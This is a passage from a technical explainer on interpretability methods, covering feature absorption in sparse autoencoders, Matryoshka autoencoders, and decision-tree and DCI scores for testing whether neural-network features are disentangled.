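*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. A general feature looks intact but fails to respond in some cases because a more specific feature responds instead. Chanin and colleagues studied it in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, using a public collection of sparse autoencoders. Identifying a word's first letter is a suitable test because the label can be read from the spelling. They showed the model a few words with their first letters, asked for the first letter of another word, and trained a linear probe to read that letter from the model's activations.

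In one autoencoder, feature 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score was 0.81, and F1 is high only if a feature responds to most S-words and to little else. But the feature did not activate on "short", although a probe recognised the word's first letter and the model could spell it. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead.

The direction of feature 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the value for feature 6510. But its activation on "short" was about five times the usual activation of feature 6510, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Setting feature 1085 to zero had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling of the word. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues removed the part of the feature's direction that lay along the probe before zeroing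 it. The information about the first letter had therefore moved into the feature for "short".

Their proof shows why training favours absorption. Let *p* be the direction for the general property, "starts with S", and *q* the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The word "short" has the activation *p* + *q*. A dictionary without absorption has one feature for each direction, and both have the value 1 on "short". In a fully absorbed dictionary, the encoder of the general feature subtracts *q*, so its value on "short" is 0, and the decoder direction of the specific feature becomes *p* + *q*. Both dictionaries reconstruct "short" exactly, but absorption reduces the sum of the feature values from 2 to 1. Intermediate degrees of absorption also reconstruct it exactly.

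The proof leaves out the length of the decoder directions. Absorption still lowers the penalty when this length is included, as in the loss of Templeton and colleagues. The absorbed direction has length 1.41, so the penalty falls from 2 to 1.41.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data in which four properties had known directions. When the properties occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one property could occur only together with a second, more general one, the feature for the general property stopped responding whenever the specific one was present. In a further test where the strength of the general property varied, its feature had the value 0.22 instead of 1.00 on a typical input with both properties, and fell to zero when the general property was somewhat weaker. A threshold on such a feature would miss these inputs.

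One measure of absorption starts with tokens whose first letter a probe recognises but on which all the main features for that letter are inactive. It counts a token as absorbed if one other feature points partly along the probe's direction and affects the model's spelling much more than any other feature does. Absorption appeared in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more frequent in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measure probably understates the problem, because it ignores cases in which several features share the absorbed property.

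Bricken and colleagues found a similar gap in 2023. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the text in their data but 81 per cent of the tokens on which one of their features was active. Yet that feature was inactive on several examples of the Arabic definite article, where another Arabic feature was active.

Without labels, such gaps are easy to miss. The examples that activate feature 6510 most strongly all start with S, so a person who reads only these would see nothing wrong. To find the gap, a check has to include words that start with S but do not activate the feature.

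### Matryoshka autoencoders

Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, to remove the incentive for splitting and absorption. It orders its features in a list and trains several reconstructions at once, each using more of the list than the one before. Their main experiment on Gemma-2-2B used five reconstructions. The smallest could use only the first 2,048 features, the next the first 6,144, and the largest all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors of all five.

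Suppose that "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 features and "short" comes much later. If "starts with S" does not activate on the word "short", the smallest reconstruction contains neither *p* nor *q*, and its squared error is 2. If it does activate, the error is 1. Absorption therefore incurs a penalty that an ordinary autoencoder does not impose. The penalty disappears if both features belong to the same group, because every reconstruction that includes one then includes the other.

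The comparison model was a BatchTopK autoencoder, which applies the top-k rule to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active features than others. With an average of 40 active features per token, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka version and 0.49 for the comparison model. The Matryoshka version needed one feature per first letter on average, compared with three for the other model. The Matryoshka reconstruction explained 70 per cent of the variance instead of 72, and the five nested reconstructions increased training time by about half.

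As dictionary size increased, the Matryoshka autoencoder improved or held steady on almost all measures, while other designs often got worse. This removes one of the stronger objections to large dictionaries. But the first-letter task is a narrow test, and training pushes only the features at the top of the list to stay general. A Matryoshka autoencoder is also still a sparse autoencoder, so its features may not correspond to the true factors, and a different seed can produce a different dictionary.

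### Why a good reconstruction does not show that features are separate

Reconstruction error measures how much of the layer a dictionary preserves. If an autoencoder explains 65 per cent of the variance, the missing 35 per cent may include something the network uses. Researchers can test this by putting the reconstruction back into the network and measuring how much worse its predictions become. In the comparison by Bussmann and colleagues, the Matryoshka autoencoder did about as well as its competitors on this test when many features were active, although it reconstructed the activations slightly less well.

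But mixed features can also reconstruct the activations exactly. The raw activations do, and so does any rotation of them. The small dictionary reconstructs (3, 4) exactly whether it uses separate features for red and triangle or one feature for both. In the proof by Chanin and colleagues, the reconstruction error is zero at every degree of absorption, so it can't be used to measure absorption.

Jacquier and colleagues measured the similarity of the pictures that most strongly activated each feature of a trained autoencoder, a score they call monosemanticity. For one image model and one collection of photographs, a standard top-k autoencoder explained 65.9 per cent of the variance and had a mean monosemanticity of 0.189. Adding a penalty on features outside the top k raised the mean score to 0.290, and the autoencoder still explained 65.8 per cent of the variance.

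Allowing more active features improved reconstruction but reduced monosemanticity. For the same image model on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, raising *k* from 32 to 128 increased the standard autoencoder's explained variance from 77.6 to 83.9 per cent and lowered its monosemanticity from 0.346 to 0.155. Choosing the autoencoder with the lowest reconstruction error would therefore have meant choosing the features with the least coherent pictures.

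Monosemanticity is only a partial test, because two features that respond to the same concept can both score well. The sum of the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty is also incomplete as a test, because absorption and composition lower it. Templeton and colleagues found this combined loss a useful guide to interpretable dictionaries but had little confidence that it was the best one. Bricken and colleagues had earlier looked for a single number based on the total information in the dictionary and the data, but gave up because it did not generally track how interpretable the features seemed.

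### Changing the network itself

One can also build or retrain the network so that its own features are separate. Bricken and colleagues tried this by forcing language models' activations to be sparse, in some cases allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. This removed superposition, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things, for the reason their single-neuron example illustrates.

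In *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability via Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer*, Hu, Duan and colleagues (2025) replaced only the final layer of an image classifier. In an ordinary ResNet-50, each class score is a weighted sum of the last hidden features, and the weights can be positive or negative. In the new layer, neither the features nor the weights can be negative. A class score therefore can't depend on a cancellation like M1 + M3 − M2, which recovers shape from the three mixed features in the example of squares and circles.

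The layer is Bayesian because it treats features and weights as random quantities. Both start from gamma distributions, which cover only positive numbers and can concentrate near zero. Training adjusts these distributions to predict the correct class well without moving too far from this starting point, and a threshold sets small values to exactly zero. The layer can draw features and weights repeatedly for each picture, and the spread of the resulting predictions shows how uncertain the prediction is.

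Hu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with this layer from scratch on ImageNet. Its accuracy was 77.01 per cent, compared with 75.33 per cent for the ordinary network. To measure how separate the features were, they used one of Do and Tran's scores, the information about the image that a feature carries and the other features do not. The score rose from 0.0150 to 0.0259 for the top-ranked feature and from 0.0023 to 0.0044 on average over all features.

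In another experiment, they kept the earlier layers of a trained network fixed and adjusted only the new layer. Accuracy on ImageNet was still 75.7 per cent when only 0.24 per cent of the final weights were non-zero. With so few weights, it is practical to see which features a class depends on, but the features themselves are no easier to understand.

Their theoretical guarantee covers only some features. It treats the layer as an ordinary factorisation of a table into two non-negative tables and requires a particular pattern of zeros in the weights. The gamma distributions and the threshold make such a pattern more likely but do not ensure it. Bricken and colleagues' objection also applies in part, because this network too learns by predicting labels, and a mixed feature may help it predict them.

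A sparse autoencoder gives an imperfect description of an existing network, whereas retraining ResNet-50 with a non-negative final layer produces a different network. The new network's features may be more separate, but they are not evidence of what the original network's neurons represented.

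## How a decision tree tests whether features are separate

A decision tree can test whether the features of a rewritten hidden layer are separate, using only a task label for each input. The tree predicts the label from the features, and each of its rules may use only one feature. A very small tree predicts the label accurately if one feature carries the factor that decides it, but the tree needs more rules or makes more mistakes if several features share that factor.

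### Growing a tree

A decision tree passes each input through a series of rules of the form "is feature *j* at most *t*?" until the input reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. These rules are called axis-aligned splits because, in a plot with one axis per feature, each rule makes a cut at a right angle to one axis.

scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the manual page of a widely used software library, describes the standard growing procedure, CART. The program scores every candidate split, meaning every feature combined with every threshold that divides the inputs differently. The score depends on how mixed the labels are in a group of inputs, which the program measures with the Gini impurity:

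*H* = Σ *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ)

Here *p*ₖ is the share of the group that belongs to class *k*. The impurity is 0 if the group contains a single class and 0.5 if it contains two equally common classes. A split that divides *n* inputs into a left group of *n*ₗ and a right group of *n*ᵣ has the score

*G* = (*n*ₗ/*n*)*H*ₗ + (*n*ᵣ/*n*)*H*ᵣ

The program chooses the split with the lowest score and repeats the search within each of the two groups. It stops splitting a group when the group is pure or too small, or when the tree reaches its depth limit, the largest number of rules that any input may pass through.

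Suppose the label is the shape in the 18 pictures of squares and circles, which come in three sizes and three positions. In the disentangled list, a split on the shape feature separates squares from circles and lowers the impurity from 0.5 to 0. The entangled list has M1 (shape plus size), M2 (size plus position) and M3 (shape plus position), which together allow ten splits. One of the best is "is M1 at most 1.5?", which separates the three small squares from the other six squares and nine circles. This split lowers the impurity to (15/18) × 0.48 = 0.4, and a tree that stops there labels 12 of the 18 pictures correctly.

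The procedure is greedy, meaning it picks the best split at each step and never revises an earlier one. According to the scikit-learn documentation, the result may not be the best possible tree, and small changes in the data can produce a completely different one. A careful evaluator therefore grows trees on several random samples of the data and reports the spread of the scores.

### A model too weak to do the disentangling

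Such tests follow a principle from *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2016). The downstream classifier should have "no capacity to do the disentangling itself", so that it can succeed only if the representation has already separated the factors.

Their own test used artificial pictures with known factors. They took pairs of pictures that differed in one factor, such as size or horizontal position, and trained a linear classifier to identify that factor from the change in the features. A model they had trained to separate the factors scored about as well as the true factors. An untrained copy of the model, the principal and independent components of the pictures, and the raw pixels all scored significantly lower.

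A linear classifier can undo a rotation, so it could normally succeed even when the features are mixed. Higgins and colleagues prevented this by giving the classifier only the absolute size of each feature's change, divided by the largest change. In the earlier example of grey discs, a change in size then gives (1, 0) and a change in brightness gives (0, 1), which a linear classifier can easily distinguish. For the rotated features *u* and *v*, either change gives (1, 1), so even a very flexible classifier could only guess.

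A shallow decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold and cannot add or subtract features first.

### The same information, rotated by 45 degrees

Let *a* and *b* be independent standard Gaussian factors, and let the label be "yes" if *a* exceeds 0 and "no" otherwise. One representation consists of *a* and *b* themselves. The other applies the 45-degree rotation from the disc example, giving *u* = (*a* + *b*)/√2 and *v* = (*b* − *a*)/√2. Since *a* = (*u* − *v*)/√2, the label is "yes" exactly when *u* is greater than *v*.

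On *a* and *b*, the rule "is *a* at most 0?" gives 100 per cent accuracy. On *u* and *v*, the accuracy is easiest to calculate after replacing each value with its percentile, which does not affect a tree because a threshold depends only on the order of the values. Since *u* and *v* are independent, their percentiles fill a unit square evenly. With the percentile of *u* on the horizontal axis and that of *v* on the vertical axis, the label is "yes" below the diagonal and "no" above it.

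1. One split at *u* = 0 cuts the square into a left and a right half. The tree answers "yes" on the right, where it is wrong for the triangle above the diagonal. This triangle has two sides of length 1/2 and therefore an area of 1/8. The left half contains an equal error, so the total error is 1/4 and the accuracy is 75 per cent.
2. A second split divides the right half at the 75th percentile of *v*, which is *v* = 0.674, with "yes" below and "no" above. Two triangles with sides of 1/4 remain wrong, each with an area of 1/32. In the left half, the matching threshold is −0.674. Four such triangles make a total error of 1/8, so the accuracy is 87.5 per cent.

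These thresholds give the best possible accuracy, but the growing procedure minimises impurity instead. In the right half, the Gini score is 0.208 at *v* = 0.674 and 0.201 at about 0.476, so a tree grown on plenty of data would place its second thresholds near ±0.476 and reach 86.6 per cent accuracy.

The error falls slowly as the tree adds splits. A single split crosses the diagonal at most once, so *s* splits divide it into at most *s* + 1 pieces. Each piece lies in one leaf, and that leaf also contains the whole small square that has the piece as its diagonal. Because a leaf gives one answer, it is wrong on half of that square. The total error is smallest when all pieces are equal in length, at 1/(2(*s* + 1)). A tree whose splits form a staircase along the diagonal reaches this minimum.

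| Measurement | Features *a* and *b* | Features *u* and *v* |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one split | 100% | 75% |
| Accuracy of the best tree of depth two | 100% | 87.5% |
| Fewest splits for 95% accuracy | 1 | 9 |
| Fewest splits for 99% accuracy | 1 | 49 |
| Accuracy of a linear probe | 100% | 100% |

Rotating the features doesn't affect the linear probe, because its weights can rotate with them. The probe can compute *a* with weights 1 and 0 on *a* and *b*, or with weights 0.71 and −0.71 on *u* and *v*. No rule in a tree can compute *u* − *v*, so the tree has to approximate the diagonal with steps.

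A single split on a feature tilted θ degrees away from *a* misclassifies the inputs for which the feature and *a* have different signs, which make up θ/180 of all inputs. Accuracy therefore falls linearly with the angle. A tilt of 10 degrees lowers it from 100 to 94.4 per cent, so the test also detects partial mixing.

The toy example is unusual only in how simple it is. Good, Kovach and colleagues (2023) point out in *Feature Learning for Interpretable, Performant Decision Trees* that even a perfect tree-growing method can need an arbitrarily large axis-aligned tree for simple data, although a small tree may be enough after the data are transformed.

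Experiments on ordinary tables of data show the same sensitivity to rotation. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared large collections of trees with neural networks on 45 datasets, whose columns typically have a meaning of their own, such as age or weight. The trees were more accurate on the original columns, but the neural networks were more accurate after a random rotation of the columns in the classification datasets. *TabPFN* (2022) reports that a common tree-based method lost most of its predictive accuracy under rotation, while a simple neural network was unaffected. So even combining hundreds of trees does not easily compensate for a rotation when the training data are limited.

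### Ways to read the result

The simplest measure is accuracy at a fixed depth. This sets the same limit on the number of rules for every representation, but the depth has to suit the label. A tree of depth *d* has at most 2ᵈ leaves, so it needs a depth of at least four to predict all the classes of a ten-class label, however separate the features are. Too much depth hides the difference between representations. In the rotation example, the gap falls from 25 percentage points at depth one to 12.5 at depth two.

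Counting the splits needed to reach a fixed accuracy avoids this problem, because the count still differs when both representations eventually do well. To reach 95 per cent accuracy, a tree needs one split on the factors and nine on the rotated features. The comparison is only possible if both representations can reach the chosen accuracy.

Average path length is the average number of rules an input passes through before it reaches a leaf. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, preferred it to the number of splits because it counts the steps a person would follow for a typical prediction. For example, suppose one rule sends 90 per cent of the inputs straight to a leaf, and the rest pass through a complete tree of depth three. The whole tree has eight splits but an average path length of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3. A complete tree of depth three on its own has seven splits and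 an average path length of 3. Counting splits would make the first tree look slightly more complex, although most of its predictions take one step.

Wu and colleagues penalised path length during training, a method they called tree regularisation. They fitted a tree to the network's own yes-or-no predictions, measured its average path length, and trained the network to keep that length short. On an artificial task, networks trained this way predicted well with trees that had an average path length of 10, while networks trained with ordinary penalties needed path lengths of more than 25 for the same quality. The trees in this study split on the network's inputs, such as vital signs, but one can calculate the same measure for trees that split on hidden features.

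A short path is weak evidence that features are separate if the tree predicts badly. The trees of Wu and colleagues agreed with their networks on 81 to 93 per cent of test cases, depending on the task. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019) therefore keeps the tree's accuracy setting fixed when measuring path length. Comparisons of hidden representations need the same precaution, because a tree can always shorten its paths by misclassifying difficult inputs.

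### Labels that depend on several factors

A tree test measures how well features line up with one label, which may be a poor guide to the factors. Suppose the label in the rotation example is whether *a* + *b* exceeds 0. One split on *u* then gives 100 per cent accuracy, while one split on *a* or *b* gives only 75 per cent, so the test would score the mixed features higher than the true factors. According to the impossibility theorem, a label supplies information that unlabelled data lack, but this label supplies it only about the sum.

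Another difficult label is whether *a* and *b* have the same sign. Splitting on *a* and then on *b* predicts it perfectly, but no single split on either factor improves on guessing. Every possible first split therefore has a Gini score of 0.5, which gives the greedy procedure no basis for choosing the right one. The scikit-learn documentation lists this type of problem as hard for trees to learn. However, *a* and *b* have the same sign exactly when *u* is further from 0 than *v*, so the single split at *u* = 0.674 reaches 62.5 per cent accuracy. A test with one split would therefore rank the mixed features higher for this label too.

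If the label depends on ten factors, a shallow tree will do badly on any representation, so a low score alone is not evidence against a rewriting method. The usual control is to run the same tree on the raw activations, and only the difference between the two scores is informative. This comparison cannot correct for a label like *a* + *b* > 0, because a raw neuron might respond to exactly that sum. Testing several labels that each depend on few factors is safer. The label that a network learned to predict is often unsuitable, since a scene category such as "kitchen" depends on many objects at once.

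### Redundant features

A tree ignores features it does not need. Grinsztajn and colleagues note that removing redundant features should not affect tree-based models, and the same holds for adding them. If a representation contains *a*, *b*, *u* and *v*, a tree splits on *a* and scores 100 per cent, even though half the features are mixtures. If it contains a hundred copies of *a*, the tree splits on one and again scores 100 per cent. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether only a few features carry each factor, which is part of the definition of a disentangled representation.

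A random rotation of all the features helps to detect such copies, because it normally lowers accuracy for a clean list like *a* and *b* but not for a very redundant one. Suppose a list has a hundred copies of *a* and one copy of *b*. Each rotated feature is a random combination of all 101, and it usually stays close to *a* because almost all of them are *a*. Its typical tilt is about 6 degrees, so a single split on it reaches about 97 per cent accuracy. A high score that barely falls after rotation therefore shows that the factor dominates the layer, not that training gave it its own axis. Another simple check is to remove the feature that the tree used and grow a new tree, since accuracy stays high if other copies remain.

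### Wide dictionaries

The long feature lists of sparse autoencoders give a tree many more splits to choose from, and some of these will suit the label by chance. In the rotation example, suppose a dictionary consists of 99 directions drawn at random in the plane of *a* and *b*. On average, the direction closest to the axis of *a* is only 0.9 degrees away from it, and one split on that feature gives about 99.5 per cent accuracy. The dictionary contains a nearly perfect feature for *a*, even though none of its features were learned from the data and nearly all the others are mixtures.

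The control is a random dictionary of the same width, with the same number of active features per input. It is needed because a two-dimensional example doesn't show how much chance would help in a real network. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are usually almost at right angles to any given factor, so chance should help less than in two dimensions. But real activations may vary mostly along a few directions, which could offset this.

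Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that such controls can score almost as well as fully trained autoencoders. They trained autoencoders with tens of thousands of features on language models, but in the controls they fixed one part at its random starting values or kept it close to them. When they measured how well a few features could predict a concept, the controls scored 0.69 and the fully trained autoencoders 0.72. This measurement did not use decision trees, and the controls were not completely random because their other parts still learned. But without the controls, a score of 0.72 would look like much stronger evidence.

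A wide dictionary also makes it easier for the tree to fit noise. According to the scikit-learn documentation, trees tend to overfit, or learn accidental patterns in the training data, when there are many features and few examples. Accuracy should therefore be measured on inputs not used to grow the tree.

### Trees that are too deep

A deep tree with 49 splits recovers *a* from *u* and *v* almost perfectly, which is what Higgins and colleagues wanted to rule out. The two representations then score 100 and 99 per cent. A tree with enough splits can also memorise its training data, and Good and colleagues note that an unconstrained tree can always fit separable data perfectly.

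To control for memorising, the experimenter assigns the labels to the inputs at random, grows a tree of the same depth and measures its accuracy. If this tree fits the shuffled labels of its training data almost as well as the original tree fits the real ones, training accuracy is not evidence about the features. On new inputs, completely shuffled labels should give an accuracy close to guessing, so the control is useful there only if the shuffled labels keep some structure.

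*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests language probes by giving each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can predict these labels in new sentences by memorising words. The paper defines a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

A good control also preserves any pattern that the tree could use to score well without using the factor of interest. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to separate successful from failed hidden states of language models. Some positions in the text had higher success rates than others, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. The control shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate. The real probes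 beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The equivalent in a tree test on video frames would be to shuffle labels only among frames of the same scene.

A weakness of selectivity is that accuracy on a control task depends on the representation as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe could learn a control task, but when *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task with a network whose weights were random, accuracy fell substantially. A representation that keeps many details about each input makes random labels easier to memorise, which lowers its selectivity even if its features are perfectly separate.

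A shuffled-label test also cannot detect a tree that rebuilds a factor from mixed features. The 49-split staircase works just as well on new data and would do no better than guessing on shuffled labels, so its selectivity is high. A depth limit and a random rotation guard against this problem. If the scores before and after a rotation are almost equal, the tree may be deep enough to undo the rotation, and the experimenter should repeat the test with a shallower tree.

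### Splits on several features

An oblique split compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, so its cut can have any direction. On the rotated pair, the single rule "is 0.71*u* − 0.71*v* at most 0?" gives 100 per cent accuracy. A tree with unrestricted oblique splits is therefore at least as powerful as a linear probe and cannot test alignment.

A *sparse* oblique tree lies between these extremes because it is penalized for using more features. The usual penalty is L1, the sum of the absolute weights. For weight vectors of length 1, the penalty is 1 when the split uses *a* alone and 1.41 when it uses *u* and *v* equally. The number of non-zero weights per split is then a further measurement. A split needs one weight for a factor that occupies one feature and three for a factor that three features share. A sparse oblique tree suits the definition of a disentangled representation,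 which allows a few features per factor, better than an axis-aligned tree does.

Finding such splits is harder. An axis-aligned search can try every candidate, but Good and colleagues note that finding the best oblique split is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán, in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, use an approximate method, Tree Alternating Optimization:

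1. Begin with a tree of fixed shape and random weights.
2. Take a splitting rule at the deepest level. For each input that reaches it, find out whether the left or the right branch would give the better prediction.
3. Fit a linear classifier with an L1 penalty that sends each input to its better branch.
4. Do the same for the other rules at that level, then move up level by level to the top. Give each leaf the most common class among its inputs.
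5. Repeat until the predictions stop improving, and remove rules whose weights have all become zero.

They applied the method to the last convolutional layer of LeNet-5, a small image classifier they had trained on pictures of ten kinds of clothing. The layer has 400 features. The best axis-aligned tree from CART had 5,567 nodes, a depth of 31 and a test error of 23.4 per cent. A sparse oblique tree with a depth of 5 and 12 leaves had an error of 11.7 per cent, about one percentage point higher than the network's.

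Each split in the oblique tree used between 32 and 219 of the 400 features, which weakens the evidence that the features are separate. Separating sneakers from bags took 32 features, and separating coats from shirts took 193. These splits are sparse only compared with the network's own layers.

Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2024), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, obtained a similar result with VGG16, a larger image network, on 16 classes of photographs. Their tree had 39 nodes and used 1,366 of the layer's 8,192 features. Its test error was 7.90 per cent, compared with 6.79 per cent for the network. With a stronger penalty, a tree with one leaf per class used only 408 features, but its error rose to 9.56 per cent. When they kept only the 1,366 features and set the rest to zero, the network made almost the same predictions. This is good evidence that the tree had found features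 the network relies on.

The number of neurons a split uses is weak evidence about whether features are separate. A split that needs a hundred neurons may be undoing a mixture, or it may be combining a hundred clean features because the classes differ in many ways. The poor result of the axis-aligned tree on LeNet-5 is ambiguous for the same reason. Growing both kinds of tree on a randomly rotated copy of the layer would help to distinguish these explanations. If the neurons are aligned with the classes, the rotation should increase the number of non-zero weights.

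## Tree-based scores when the true factors are known

A decision tree grown on one label tests the features only against the factors that decide that label. If a data set records every factor of every input, one can grow a tree for each factor and see which features it uses to predict that factor. Researchers have built image data sets for this purpose. MPI3D-Real contains about a million photographs of a robot arm holding an object, with seven varying factors: the colour, shape and size of the object, the height of the camera, the colour of the background, and two rotations of the arm. These factors allow 6 × 6 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 40 × 40 = 1,036,800 combinations, or roughly one per photograph. Cars3D is smaller, with about 17,500 computer-drawn pictures of cars and three recorded factors. Because the factors are known, researchers can use these data sets to check methods meant for data without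 recorded factors.

### The DCI score, step by step

The best-known tree-based score is DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness). Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams proposed it in 2018, and *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) restated and extended it. For a representation with *L* features and a data set with *K* factors, the calculation has five steps.

1. Train one probe per factor to predict that factor from all the features. The usual probe is a random forest, which combines many trees grown on random samples of the data. The linear alternative is the lasso, a weighted sum with an L1 penalty on the weights.
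2. Measure how much each probe relied on each feature. For a forest, this is the Gini importance, the total drop in impurity from all splits on the feature. For the lasso, it is the absolute size of the weight. Scale the importances so that they add up to 1 for each factor, and enter them in a table *R* with one row per feature and one column per factor.
3. For disentanglement, divide each row by its sum to get the shares *P*ᵢₖ, and compute *D*ᵢ = 1 + Σ *P*ᵢₖ log *P*ᵢₖ, with logarithms to base *K*. This is 1 minus the entropy of the row. It equals 1 if the feature matters for one factor only and 0 if it matters equally for all. The overall score *D* is an average in which each feature counts in proportion to its row sum.
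4. For completeness, do the same with the columns, using logarithms to base *L*. A factor scores 1 if its probe needs a single feature. The overall score *C* is the plain average over factors.
5. For informativeness, subtract each probe's prediction error from 1 and average over factors.

Disentanglement and completeness correspond to what Carbonneau and colleagues call modularity and compactness.

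Suppose a representation of the grey discs has two features, and the forests produce these importances:

| | Size | Brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Feature 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The entropy of each row is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469, so disentanglement is 1 − 0.469 ≈ 0.53. Completeness is the same because the table is symmetric. If every entry were 0.5, both scores would be 0. A little mixing lowers the scores sharply. A 99/1 split gives 0.92 and a 90/10 split gives 0.53, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that the features are half mixed.

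The two scores can differ when the table isn't symmetric. If one feature carries size and two others share brightness equally, disentanglement is 1 but completeness is 0.68. If one feature carries both factors and the other carries neither, disentanglement is 0 but completeness is 1.

The mixed list M1, M2 and M3 from the pictures of squares and circles shows why informativeness needs a separate score. A linear probe recovers each factor exactly, using formulas such as (M1 + M3 − M2)/2, and the three weights in each formula have the same absolute size. Disentanglement and completeness are therefore both 0, but informativeness is 1.

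Eastwood and colleagues prove that if there are as many features as factors, the probe is linear, and all three scores are 1, then the features are the true factors up to order and sign. With a non-linear probe, each feature is an invertible function of one factor, but only if the importance measure is zero exactly when the probe ignores the feature. Measures based on average performance can break this condition, because the effects of a feature that sometimes helps and sometimes hurts may average out to zero.

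### How much capacity a probe needs

Informativeness depends on the probe's capacity, which none of the three scores captures. Eastwood and colleagues therefore add *explicitness*, which measures how quickly the prediction error falls as capacity increases. With random forests, capacity can be the maximum depth of the trees.

The evaluator trains probes at a series of capacities and plots their losses on new data against capacity. To compute explicitness, the evaluator takes the area between this curve and the representation's lowest loss, divides it by the area of a triangle, and subtracts the result from 1. The triangle represents a loss that falls in a straight line from the level of guessing to the best possible value.

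Suppose guessing gives a loss of 1, the best possible loss is 0, and the evaluator tries depths 1, 2 and 3. If a representation's losses are 0.4, 0.1 and 0, the area under its loss curve is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.3. The triangle has an area of 1, so explicitness is 1 − 0.3/1 = 0.7. Losses of 1, 0.5 and 0 give an explicitness of 0, and a representation that reaches a loss of 0 at depth 1 scores 1.

Pure noise also gets an explicitness score of 1, because its loss is equally bad at every tree depth, which makes the area zero. So explicitness is useful only alongside informativeness.

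The second addition is *size*, the number of factors divided by the number of features. Eastwood and colleagues trained plain autoencoders of different widths on MPI3D-Real. Explicitness was 0.71 with 7 features, 0.90 with 100 and 0.93 with 500, while size fell from 1 to 0.01. A linear probe has more weights when it has more inputs, so part of a very wide representation's apparent ease of use comes from the probe's extra capacity.

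Eastwood and colleagues also tested whether the scores predict usefulness. They trained 30 representations and gave weak probes 14 new tasks, such as deciding whether a factor lies above its median. Explicitness had a correlation of 0.96 with the performance of neural-network probes and 0.88 with that of forests. Disentanglement and completeness correlated much less with the performance of neural-network probes. The high correlations for explicitness are partly expected, because the tasks were simple functions of the same factors and explicitness already measures how well weak probes do relative to strong ones.

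### How the choice of probe changes the verdict

The same comparison included five representations whose quality is easy to judge in advance. The first two were the true factors with a little noise and the true factors mixed evenly by a linear transformation. The third came from a β-VAE. This is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a short list of features and redraws the picture from them, under a penalty that pushes the features towards independent bell curves. The β-VAE strengthens this penalty to encourage disentanglement. The last two were the 512 activations of an image classifier trained on ImageNet and the raw pixels. The scores below are for MPI3D-Real, averaged over three seeds.

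| Representation | Disentanglement, neural-network probe | Disentanglement, random forest | Explicitness, neural-network probe | Explicitness, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True factors with noise | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Linear mixture of true factors | 0.13 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| β-VAE | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Trained image classifier | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Raw pixels | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

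The linear mixture is perfectly easy for a neural network whose smallest version is a linear probe, but harder for a forest, as with the rotated discs.

The result for raw pixels is harder to accept. With a neural-network probe, the pixels are far less disentangled than the β-VAE's features, but with a forest they score 0.84, more than twice the β-VAE's score. A likely reason is that a picture has thousands of pixels, so the forest for each factor can use different ones. A pixel in the corner may be enough to predict the background colour, and pixels near the object may be enough to predict the object's colour. Disentanglement is high if only one probe uses each pixel, even if that pixel would also change when the arm moves. The importance table records which features the probes used, and this can differ from what the features respond to. The same effect could raise the score of a sparse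 autoencoder with tens of thousands of features.

Neural networks have no built-in measure of feature importance, so Eastwood and colleagues used SAGE, which measures how much each feature contributes to predictive performance. They acknowledge that SAGE may not meet the condition in their proof. The choice of importance measure therefore adds to the difference between the probes.

### Logistic regression and boosted trees on thousands of models

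If separate features are easier to read one at a time, trees should benefit from them more than linear probes do, and both might need fewer examples. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) tested this on more than 14,000 models in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They trained six variants of the variational autoencoder on eight image datasets with known factors, using six penalty strengths per variant and 50 random seeds per setting. Each model compressed an image into ten features.

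For each model, Locatello and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict each factor from the ten features, then averaged the accuracies. They did this with both logistic regression, a linear method for predicting categories, and gradient-boosted trees, a series of small trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They trained both kinds of classifier on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples and measured their accuracy on new pictures.

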